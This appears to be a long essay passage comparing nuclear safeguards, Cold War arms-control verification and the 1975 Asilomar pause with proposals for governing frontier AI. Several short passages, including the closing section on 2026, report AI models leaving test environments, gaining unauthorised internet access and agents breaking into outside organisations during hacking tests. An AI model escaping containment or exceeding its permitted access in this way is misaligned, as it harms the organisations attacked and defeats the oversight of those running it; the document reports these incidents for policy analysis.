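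Iraq exposed the worst gap in the original system. It was a party to the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with far wider powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret enrichment programme, some of it in other buildings on a site that the IAEA had been visiting. One of Iraq's methods was electromagnetic separation, a Manhattan Project technique that most experts considered obsolete. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, but much of the secret work came afterwards, so *Foreign Affairs* oversimplifies when it counts Iraq among the programmes that Israeli air strikes destroyed.

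The International Atomic Energy Agency had mostly been checking whether states' declarations were correct, and it introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997 to help it check whether they were also complete. States that accept the protocol must also declare uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and relevant research, and must admit inspectors to more places, often within 24 hours. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but it remains voluntary, so a state that is hiding nuclear activities can decline it.

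Inspectors in North Korea found signs of a false declaration early on. The country admitted them in 1992 and declared that it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium on one occasion, but their samples pointed to several. When the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and left the treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had more than a decade's warning before the test but found no response that they were willing to carry through.

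In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67%, kept its stock of enriched uranium below 300 kg and gave inspectors access to its mines and centrifuge workshops. This lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it. Iran then broke the limits one after another, reached 60% enrichment in 2021 and removed many of the agency's cameras in 2022.

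In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including Natanz and Fordow, and wrecked centrifuge halls that inspectors had been able to count. The IAEA estimated that just before the attacks Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or roughly ten significant quantities, with 97% of the enrichment work already done. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. At the end of 2025 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed enrichment plants and could no longer verify where the 60% uranium was.

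### An IAEA and an NPT for AI

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who has since moved to Google DeepMind, proposed the most complete copy of these institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts with national law. Companies would notify their government before the largest training runs, submit a risk assessment and eventually wait for approval. Operators of large data centres would report how customers used them, and regulators could hold back a model that failed its safety tests. A company that refused to comply would not be allowed to accumulate AI chips.

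Belfield's International AI Agency would then harmonise these national systems. Like the IAEA, it would have two jobs, spreading the benefits of the technology and checking its safety. It would not try to stop the development of frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable models. Monitoring would begin with officials comparing what companies had published with what the rules required. Later the agency would check chip use remotely, and in time its auditors might enter data centres. Belfield points out that the IAEA's first safeguards, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Trager and colleagues had proposed an agency that would certify whole countries, much as the UN's aviation body does, whereas Belfield's would look at individual companies and facilities.

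Enforcement would come from a Secure Chips Agreement, his "NPT for AI". Countries could not import advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. Governments would first give each chip an identity number and register it, then track its ownership with random audits, and later add security features to the hardware.

The name is slightly misleading, because the NPT forbids most of its members from having nuclear weapons, while Belfield would let any certified country train the largest models. His agreement is more like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule of selling only to countries that accept full inspections. It also shares that rule's weakness, which is that a threat to withhold imports has little force against countries that don't need them. These include the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, and any country that can make good enough chips of its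 own. Belfield relies on national law to restrain the leading developers, and also proposes moving the largest training runs into a joint project of the United States, its allies and companies.

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" club, named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, combines the same elements as Belfield's plan. Benefit-sharing matters a great deal in both schemes, because without it they would consist only of export controls and inspections. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that clubs of advanced states can entrench a global hierarchy, which is also an old complaint against the NPT. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a broad agreement is likely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would be. The major powers had such a shared idea about nuclear weapons when the NPT was signed in 1968.

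### Arguments against the nuclear model

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against the whole approach. An export cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can do without. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet this condition, but the paper argues that chips don't, because smugglers have moved advanced ones into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. If open-weight models only slightly behind the best are good enough for most businesses, armies and criminals, controlling the best chips achieves little.

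Low-grade uranium ore is common, so this argument is partly based on a mistake in AI Frontiers, which describes nuclear technology as dependent on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. Enriched uranium is scarce because enrichment is difficult, and advanced chips are scarce for a similar reason. Pakistan used stolen centrifuge designs to overcome this difficulty, and its chief centrifuge engineer, A.Q. Khan, then sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Nuclear export controls delayed the spread of the technology, and according to AI Frontiers, delay is all that chip controls can achieve. But nuclear controls have delayed most countries for decades, and nobody has shown that chip controls can do the same.

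AI Frontiers also objects that a country breaking the rules on AI would not gain as suddenly as one that builds a nuclear weapon. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, so governments will go to great lengths to prevent the first one, as the strikes on Iran showed. AI becomes useful gradually, like engines or electricity, so there is no obvious moment to intervene. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might be an exception, though it calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. This is a large concession, because OpenAI proposed an IAEA-like agency to oversee superintelligence. The objection should convince people who expect AI to remain an ordinary, if powerful, technology, but not those who expect it to provide a sudden decisive advantage.

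Instead of nuclear models, AI Frontiers recommends bodies such as the American drug regulator and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for widely available technologies. Such bodies suit medical software or self-driving cars, but they would be less effective against a government secretly training a dangerous system, because they mostly deal with members that want to comply.

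The *Foreign Affairs* critique is more political. It argues that private companies, driven by commercial incentives, develop AI faster than governments can regulate it, and that the public has not yet seen a disaster. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta recently disclosed that advanced models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. This alarmed Washington, but the analysis, as translated by Minval, judges such incidents too remote from daily life to sustain a lasting system of oversight. It also cites the near-disasters of the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that nuclear order depended on luck. Those near-disasters concern the use of weapons by states that already had them, so they are weak evidence of whether inspections work.

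Because private companies control AI, other sceptics look first at domestic politics. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of a few company heads to release models that others could misuse. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Belfield also puts domestic governance first, so the disagreement is mostly about how soon international governance should follow.

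Belfield answers three common criticisms. One is that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree about AI. He replies that they agree more than people think, and that tests of new models will settle much of the remaining disagreement by showing, for example, whether a model helps people make biological weapons. This seems optimistic, because the major powers couldn't agree on what to do about North Korea even after inspectors found good evidence there. He also describes national thresholds as clustered around 10^26 FLOP, but the European Union's is ten times lower and the United States has since revoked its own.

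Belfield answers the objection that AI is intangible software by arguing that this doesn't apply to the training run, only to the finished model. If trends continue, he writes, the largest training run of 2030 will use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and will need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power. A project of that size is hard to hide, although a copy of the finished model's weights is easy to hide.

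The last criticism is that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield says most assessments consider it remarkably successful, and notes that 178 of the 193 UN members belong to it. Membership is weak evidence of success, since Iran is a member. Stronger evidence is that inspectors found the discrepancies in North Korea and kept a reliable account of Iran's declared material for as long as they had access. When the system broke down after 1991, governments were usually at fault.

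### Looking for a significant quantity of compute

Nuclear inspectors have a threshold for how much missing material is cause for alarm. An agency overseeing AI would need a similar threshold for compute, below which nobody could train a dangerous model.

The IAEA's approach to timing inspections also suits limits on AI computing quite well. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days on 100,000 H100s, if each delivers 40% of its peak speed, and about 290 days on 10,000. Inspectors could therefore visit larger clusters more often, just as the IAEA bases its timing goals on how quickly a state could use each material.

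Accounting for computation is less encouraging. At the same speed, 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If inspectors could account for 99% of that, the missing 1% would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the European reporting threshold. Inspectors face the same problem at the reprocessing plant, but there stolen plutonium at least leaves a gap in the stock. A secret training run removes no chips and leaves no particles for inspectors to swab from the walls.

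Better records could reduce the error, but the alarm level would still have to fall as algorithms became more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability halved each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in five years. The hardware equivalent of the alarm level also changes as chips become more efficient. At the power consumption of today's clusters, even 10 million H100s would draw more than 12 gigawatts, so Belfield's figure of 5 gigawatts holds only for much more efficient chips.

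Belfield expects the compute threshold to rise over time, so that it still covers only a few of the largest systems. That makes sense if the main danger comes from the newest and least understood systems. But if the danger is a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, the threshold would have to fall as methods improve, and it would cover more developers each year. The IAEA has never faced this choice, because 8 kg of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1970.

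An agency could still choose a number and revise it every year based on tests of the latest models. The inspectors' sampling plans, the detection goals and the list of companies under inspection would all depend on that number. Members would have to renegotiate it knowing which of their own projects it would stop.

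## How the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's arsenals

The IAEA's inspectors try to establish that a country is not making nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands, and wanted to know whether the other was keeping to agreed limits. Each side checked this with its own satellites and sensors and, from 1988, its own inspectors, rather than through an international agency. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026, with James McKeon) complains that people who apply nuclear ideas to AI often confuse these two kinds of checking. If Washington and Beijing agreed to a ceiling on training runs, they would need the second kind, because each would be checking a rival that already has the technology.

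### When an inspection reveals too much

An inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may also show it how to attack the other. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their arms, even when a deal would save both sides money. Coe and Vaynman reason that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could dispel that fear by opening its territory to inspectors.

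In their model, one state is tempted to arm in secret while another watches it with spies and satellites. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a deal without inspectors can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. A programme that succeeds also becomes known, so the term in brackets is the total chance that cheating is revealed. S is the two sides' combined gain from a deal, G is the cheating side's gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it.

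Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10 and k is 1. If the weapon is worth 50 to the side that cheats, the deal holds as long as τ is at least 33%. If it is worth 100, τ has to be at least 89%, which probably requires inspectors. But inspectors may learn things that would make an attack easier, which reduces S because the inspecting side now has less to lose from a war. If inspectors raise τ to 95% but their discoveries halve S, the left side comes to 4.8 and the right side is still 9, so the deal fails.

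Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern before the Cold War. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could count them. They failed to limit military aircraft because civilian factories could quickly switch to making them. Inspectors might have been able to tell civilian from military production, but Britain didn't want them to discover how low its military stocks had fallen. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein kept inspectors away from his palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his refusal as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

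The theory is hard to test strictly because nobody can measure S or G. Historians have to judge how severe the trade-off was partly from what governments said at the time. Still, the theory explains quite well what each of the main Cold War agreements covered.

| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Its own sensors | Underground test sites |
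| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Missile factories and warheads |
| INF, 1987 | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspectors, some at factory gates | Designs of permitted missiles |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Data exchange, on-site counts and satellites | Warhead designs |

### The 1963 test ban

Early in 1963 the two governments were trying to ban all nuclear tests. They could detect atmospheric tests from far away by using aircraft to collect radioactive debris, and underwater tests by their sound, which crosses oceans. Underground tests were harder to identify because seismologists couldn't always tell them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

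Daley, in a 2026 article for War on the Rocks, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not findings from seismology. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet negotiators regarded compulsory inspections as espionage. An American paper from 1963 concluded that Moscow mainly feared that inspectors would bring home information about targets. The Soviet Union wasn't opposed to inspection as such, since in 1959 it had accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had few military secrets.

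The treaty of August 1963 did not ban underground tests. It greatly reduced fallout, but the two countries then carried out more than a thousand tests underground. Some of these leaked radioactive debris across borders, which the treaty forbade.

A later treaty is the closest nuclear parallel to a threshold for computing power. In 1974 the two governments agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and each would estimate the size of the other's explosions from their seismic waves. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Much of the disagreement arose because the rock at the main Soviet test site transmitted shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so the American method overestimated the size of Soviet tests. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site, and the treaty came into force in 1990. Governments that estimated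 the size of a training run from indirect signs, such as electricity use, could easily have the same dispute.

### SALT and the choice of what to count

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspectors to verify compliance. The Soviet Union refused. American officials were privately relieved, according to evidence in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, because they didn't want Soviet inspectors in American weapons factories either.

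SALT I, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, had no inspectors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide things from them. Analysts could count missile silos and submarines in satellite photographs, but they couldn't count the missiles, which might be in storage, so the negotiators limited launchers. The Americans could keep 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviets about 1,600, with separate limits for submarines.

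Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT I succeeded where the freeze proposed in 1964 had failed because satellites had improved. That is plausible, but American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, and the balance of forces had also changed. In 1964 the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles, and a freeze would have kept it there, but by 1972 it had caught up. Both changes made agreement easier, and two cases are too few to show which mattered more.

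The limits on launchers held, but they didn't stop the arms race. Engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile, which SALT I permitted and satellite photographs couldn't show. Both countries added thousands of warheads during the 1970s. A cap on chips would have a similar weakness, because more efficient algorithms would let developers do more with the same number of chips.

The worst violation of this period was of a companion treaty on missile defence, which restricted where each side could build large warning radars. In 1983 American satellites spotted one near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow it. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft. In 1989 they admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

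### INF and the factory gate

Satellites were less useful for monitoring the missiles that worried Europeans in the 1980s, because crews could move them by truck at night. When talks on these intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) began, the United States demanded the right to inspect any place at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. As an agreement came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States, perhaps even at the factory that made Froot Loops cereal. The CIA recommended doing without on-site inspections.

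The hardest case was one Soviet factory that made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages and left the factory in closed canisters. Opening the canisters would have revealed a great deal about the SS-25, so American engineers designed a system for the factory gate. Thirty monitors lived nearby and watched the fence and the exits without entering the plant (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). They measured anything large enough to hold a banned missile and, when necessary, used an X-ray scanner that showed the dimensions of the second stage through the canister. The Soviets later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

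The Soviet leadership also changed. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, his political allies came to believe that the armed forces opposed inspections mainly to hide their disorganisation. In a 1986 debate about inspecting conventional forces, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame". The politicians overruled him. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were proposing to let inspectors inside the missile factories, which was more than the Americans wanted. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues more generally that uncertainty after a change of leadership can make arms control possible.

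The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and inspections ended on schedule in 2001. Some years later, American intelligence concluded that Russia was testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond the permitted range. The United States publicly accused Russia of this in 2014. Russia denied it and complained in turn about American launchers in Romania. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

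### START and the end of New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) allowed inspections of the long-range weapons that both countries chiefly relied on for their security. Each side had to give the other a list of its missiles and bombers, with their types and locations. Baker explains that such lists help even if they are false. A government that declares only a national total can hide undeclared weapons among many bases, but if it declares a number for each base, a visit to one of them may expose the lie.

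Inspectors arrived at short notice and counted the warheads on a missile, but the hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design. In 2005 the State Department complained that some Russian covers were so large that inspectors couldn't be sure how many warheads were underneath. The treaty also required both sides to share data from missile flight tests, but let each side hide or encrypt the data up to 11 times a year.

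New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, though it said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Reports disagree about what happened after New START expired. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while talks continued. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* says there were no talks and not even an unwritten understanding. Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time, but Washington, worried about China's growing arsenal, wanted any new agreement to include Beijing. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026)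 reports that by August Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

The mood improved slightly in the autumn. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that President Trump said in October that he was willing to discuss disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping. The Kremlin called for urgent talks but said they must take account of British and French weapons too. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the three leaders met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. That agreement falls far short of a limit that anyone could inspect.

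### Could governments check an AI treaty as well?

Baker thinks countries could verify limits on AI, with enough preparation. The 2023 study covers non-proliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet arsenals, and test bans. In each group, the strongest widely used system of checks had no known major failure and caught the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker early systems did fail, as the IAEA's did in Iraq. The record is encouraging, but it is small and would not include violations that nobody discovered.

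For AI, Baker considers rules on training large models with thousands of specialised chips, checked partly through mechanisms built into the chips. Baker takes each likely obstacle and looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame one at least as bad. Companies and armies may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost no more than those of the IAEA, which had a verification budget of about $150 million in 2022. Officials would lack precedents and legal powers, but nuclear arms control officials also lacked them, and inspected intermediate-range missiles before moving on to long-range ones.

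Baker concludes that the foreseeable difficulties could fall to levels that governments have managed before, but only if engineers develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing users' secrets. Governments would also have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they can extend quickly if they later want a stricter one.

At the Soviet factory, inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one with a single measurement. Daley wants something similar for AI, which he calls "filterability": the inspected country should be able to confirm that the checks revealed only whether it complied. He says it is still conjecture whether this can work against a determined state.

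Daley's test case is an American–Chinese agreement to declare training runs above a certain size in advance. Even though it only sets a reporting threshold, records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could gather its chips for a military project. Analysts could combine these records with satellite images and hiring data, and better AI might later extract more from the same files. If negotiators limit the records to prevent this, compliance becomes less certain, and opponents at home can demand stricter checks. Daley's central claim is that solving one of these problems can make another worse. He concedes that a country expecting a lasting lead would have little reason to join.

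Daley borrows a comparison from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Missile silos are easy to recognise and have no civilian use, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI cluster is somewhere in between, because it is easy to see but hard to interpret.

Panda and McKeon think that politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology, and expect the same for AI. They still recommend doing the technical work before an agreement seems likely. The history of the INF Treaty supports this advice. The Pentagon asked for ideas on monitoring factory gates in late 1983, just after the talks broke down, and engineers had built a full-scale demonstration site by the time the negotiators needed one.

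In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues at Uppsala University scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, giving most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. START I came first with 58.69, followed by New START with 56.84 and the INF Treaty with 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, although biological weapons are hardly less dangerous than nuclear ones. The group attributes the high scores to political symmetry, since each superpower could demand from the other whatever it accepted itself. For AI, they expect reporting duties and inspections triggered by specific events to be easier to obtain than deep access to models and training data.

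The scores come from a two-day research sprint and depend on weights the authors chose. They measure a treaty's terms, not how long it lasts, and none of the three top-scoring agreements is still in force.

### The case against counting and capping

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole project. Their paper comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that has long been sceptical of arms control. They argue that counting and capping suits weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, and an inspector's inventory would look identical. What countries compete over is computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and the authors hold that none of these is suitable for inspections or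 ceilings. (A note at the end says that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from a conversation with one of the authors.)

Dodge and Hochberg also object on political grounds. They write that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They also argue that China would gain by slowing everyone else down, because it is behind in advanced models and chips. They cite as precedents Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other powers knew about and did not punish, and what they call an extremely poor Soviet record of compliance. A later paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) adds that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Dodge and Hochberg would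 rather deny chips and chip-making tools to China and its allies, without asking for their consent, and develop AI as fast as possible.

The failure to limit aircraft between the world wars suggests that general-purpose technology is hard to control. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compare AI to electricity and add that arms control works most often for weapons that aren't especially valuable. But they think governments could verify some narrower limits, including limits on computing hardware. Inspection is possible even for technology with civilian uses, such as nuclear power. To enforce a cap on computing power, inspectors would only need to work out how much computation went into a model, not what the model is for.

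The charge about compliance is too sweeping. Baker reports that both countries are widely considered to have mostly kept to their arms limitation treaties, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the INF Treaty. A separate study in War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. Dodge and Hochberg are right that an open society has more trouble cheating than a closed one, but American negotiators during the Cold War drew the opposite conclusion from this and asked for inspectors.

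The paper's own remedy also relies on tracking chips, including those already sold. Chip denial tolerates leaks better than a cap does, so the paper doesn't contradict itself, but it can't dismiss chips as impossible to count.

Their argument is strongest on enforcement. American intelligence detected both the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile, but getting the radar dismantled took six years of argument, and Russia never gave up the missile. The delay over the radar did limited harm because the Soviets hadn't finished building it. With AI, a developer could finish a large training run and copy the model before diplomats agreed on what the evidence meant.

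## The 1975 Asilomar conference and voluntary pauses in research

Researchers can stop their own experiments at once, without waiting years for governments to negotiate a treaty. Biologists did so in 1974, soon after a few laboratories had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They put off the experiments that worried them most, met seven months later at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed on rules for starting again. People who want AI developers to slow down voluntarily often cite this as a precedent.

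### What the biologists stopped

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. The US National Academy of Sciences later asked him to lead a committee on the new methods of combining DNA.

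In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they didn't naturally have. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, into DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The group advised caution with other animal DNA but didn't ask anyone to stop working with it. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

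The letter had no legal force. Britain's Medical Research Council told its scientists to comply, and Berg later wrote that all academic and industrial laboratories had complied. Vermeer (2024) accepts his account in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND. Nobody inspected the laboratories, and Berg was judging his own initiative, but no serious violation seems to have come to light.

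About 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. They disagreed until late in the conference, when lawyers explained that the scientists and their universities might be liable if a technician fell ill. The compromise matched containment to estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice, while the riskiest needed sealed laboratories. Scientists would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Participants agreed to keep postponing a few experiments, such as those with toxin genes or DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

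The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned this compromise into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment and separate levels of biological containment for the bacteria. For some experiments, the guidelines required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory.

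The NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants. Universities that wanted its money had to set up biosafety committees, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose funding. Martin Cline, a Californian doctor, lost grants after he put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without approval. The guidelines didn't bind private companies, which could follow them voluntarily.

### How the NIH relaxed the rules

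Specialists in infectious disease met in 1977 and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to cause an epidemic, even with added genes. Two years later NIH researchers reported a direct test of the original fear, in which they put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria almost never infected the mice, although tiny doses of the virus itself were enough to infect them.

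The NIH loosened the guidelines in 1978 and again in 1980. By 1982 it had replaced the remaining prohibitions with requirements for review, and most experiments no longer needed its approval in advance. It could do this safely because each strict rule guarded against a specific event, and scientists could test how likely that event was.

Katja Grace examined the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looking for possible lessons for people worried about AI. She concluded in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) that the dangers the scientists feared were fairly immediate and turned out to be effectively nonexistent. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. The conference appears to have improved general laboratory safety and plausibly averted regulation. MIRI warns that nobody independently vetted these conclusions. If they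 are right, Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop and restart research together, but it doesn't show whether a voluntary pause would contain a real danger.

### Why the pause held, and what critics say

In 1974 only a small group of laboratories could do the recombinant DNA experiments, and most of them relied on public grants. The pause was short, covered a small part of the field and was due to end with a meeting already planned for an approximate date. Few companies stood to lose money. Vermeer gives most weight to the shared norms of this small community and to its narrow, technical agenda.

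A later attempt at a voluntary pause failed after these conditions had changed. More people had a stake in the field, commercial interests were larger, and the dispute was partly about ethics, which experiments could not settle. In 2015 scientists called for a moratorium on births from embryos with edited genes. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first such babies. Other researchers had known of his plans and had not stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

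Critics often fault Asilomar for its narrow agenda, although this helped the biologists agree. The organisers left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. They invited mostly molecular biologists and few experts in infectious disease, although such experts later did much to show that the fears were exaggerated.

Self-interest played a part too. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* reports that many participants feared heavy legislation if they failed to agree. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in the following years, but none became law. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford and the University of California applied to patent the basic method, which had been invented by Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, both signers of Berg's letter. The application didn't break the pause, and the patents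 eventually earned about $250 million. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH guidelines appeared. The pause came just before large sums of money entered the field and would have been much harder to arrange a few years later.

### RAND's comparison of four technologies

Vermeer compares genetic engineering with three other technologies to see which might be a model for AI.

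| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to developers | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer's column on genetic engineering lists military pressure as weak, which is hard to accept. Vermeer says the column describes policy around 1975, but the Soviet Union was then secretly starting a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, even though Soviet scientists joined the consensus at Asilomar. Military pressure was therefore weak only in the laboratories that other scientists could see.

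Vermeer favors nuclear controls as a model if dangerous AI stays expensive and needs hardware that governments can track. For AI with minimal risks, Vermeer favors the model of internet governance, which private bodies mostly run by consensus. If small groups can build dangerous AI cheaply, Vermeer prefers norms like those in genetic engineering to controls like the American ones on encryption. Until the late 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Determined users got it anyway, American software firms probably lost sales, and the weak versions made for export left security flaws that lasted for decades.

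Vermeer argues that a moratorium on AI would probably fail unless people first agreed on the risks. In 2023 an open letter that eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures called on laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading developers paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company the same year. Vermeer allows that an incident that made the danger obvious might change this.

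### The pauses of 2026

In February, Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped a promise from its safety policy to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The original promise had been the closest thing the industry had to an advance commitment to pause.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. Unlike Berg's group, they did not ask anyone to stop work. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for a coordinated slowdown did not yet exist.

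The same month, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. OpenAI immediately paused some work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until late August because it was worried by early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that other research continued.

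Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In August it said it had suspended outside tests of hacking skills and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

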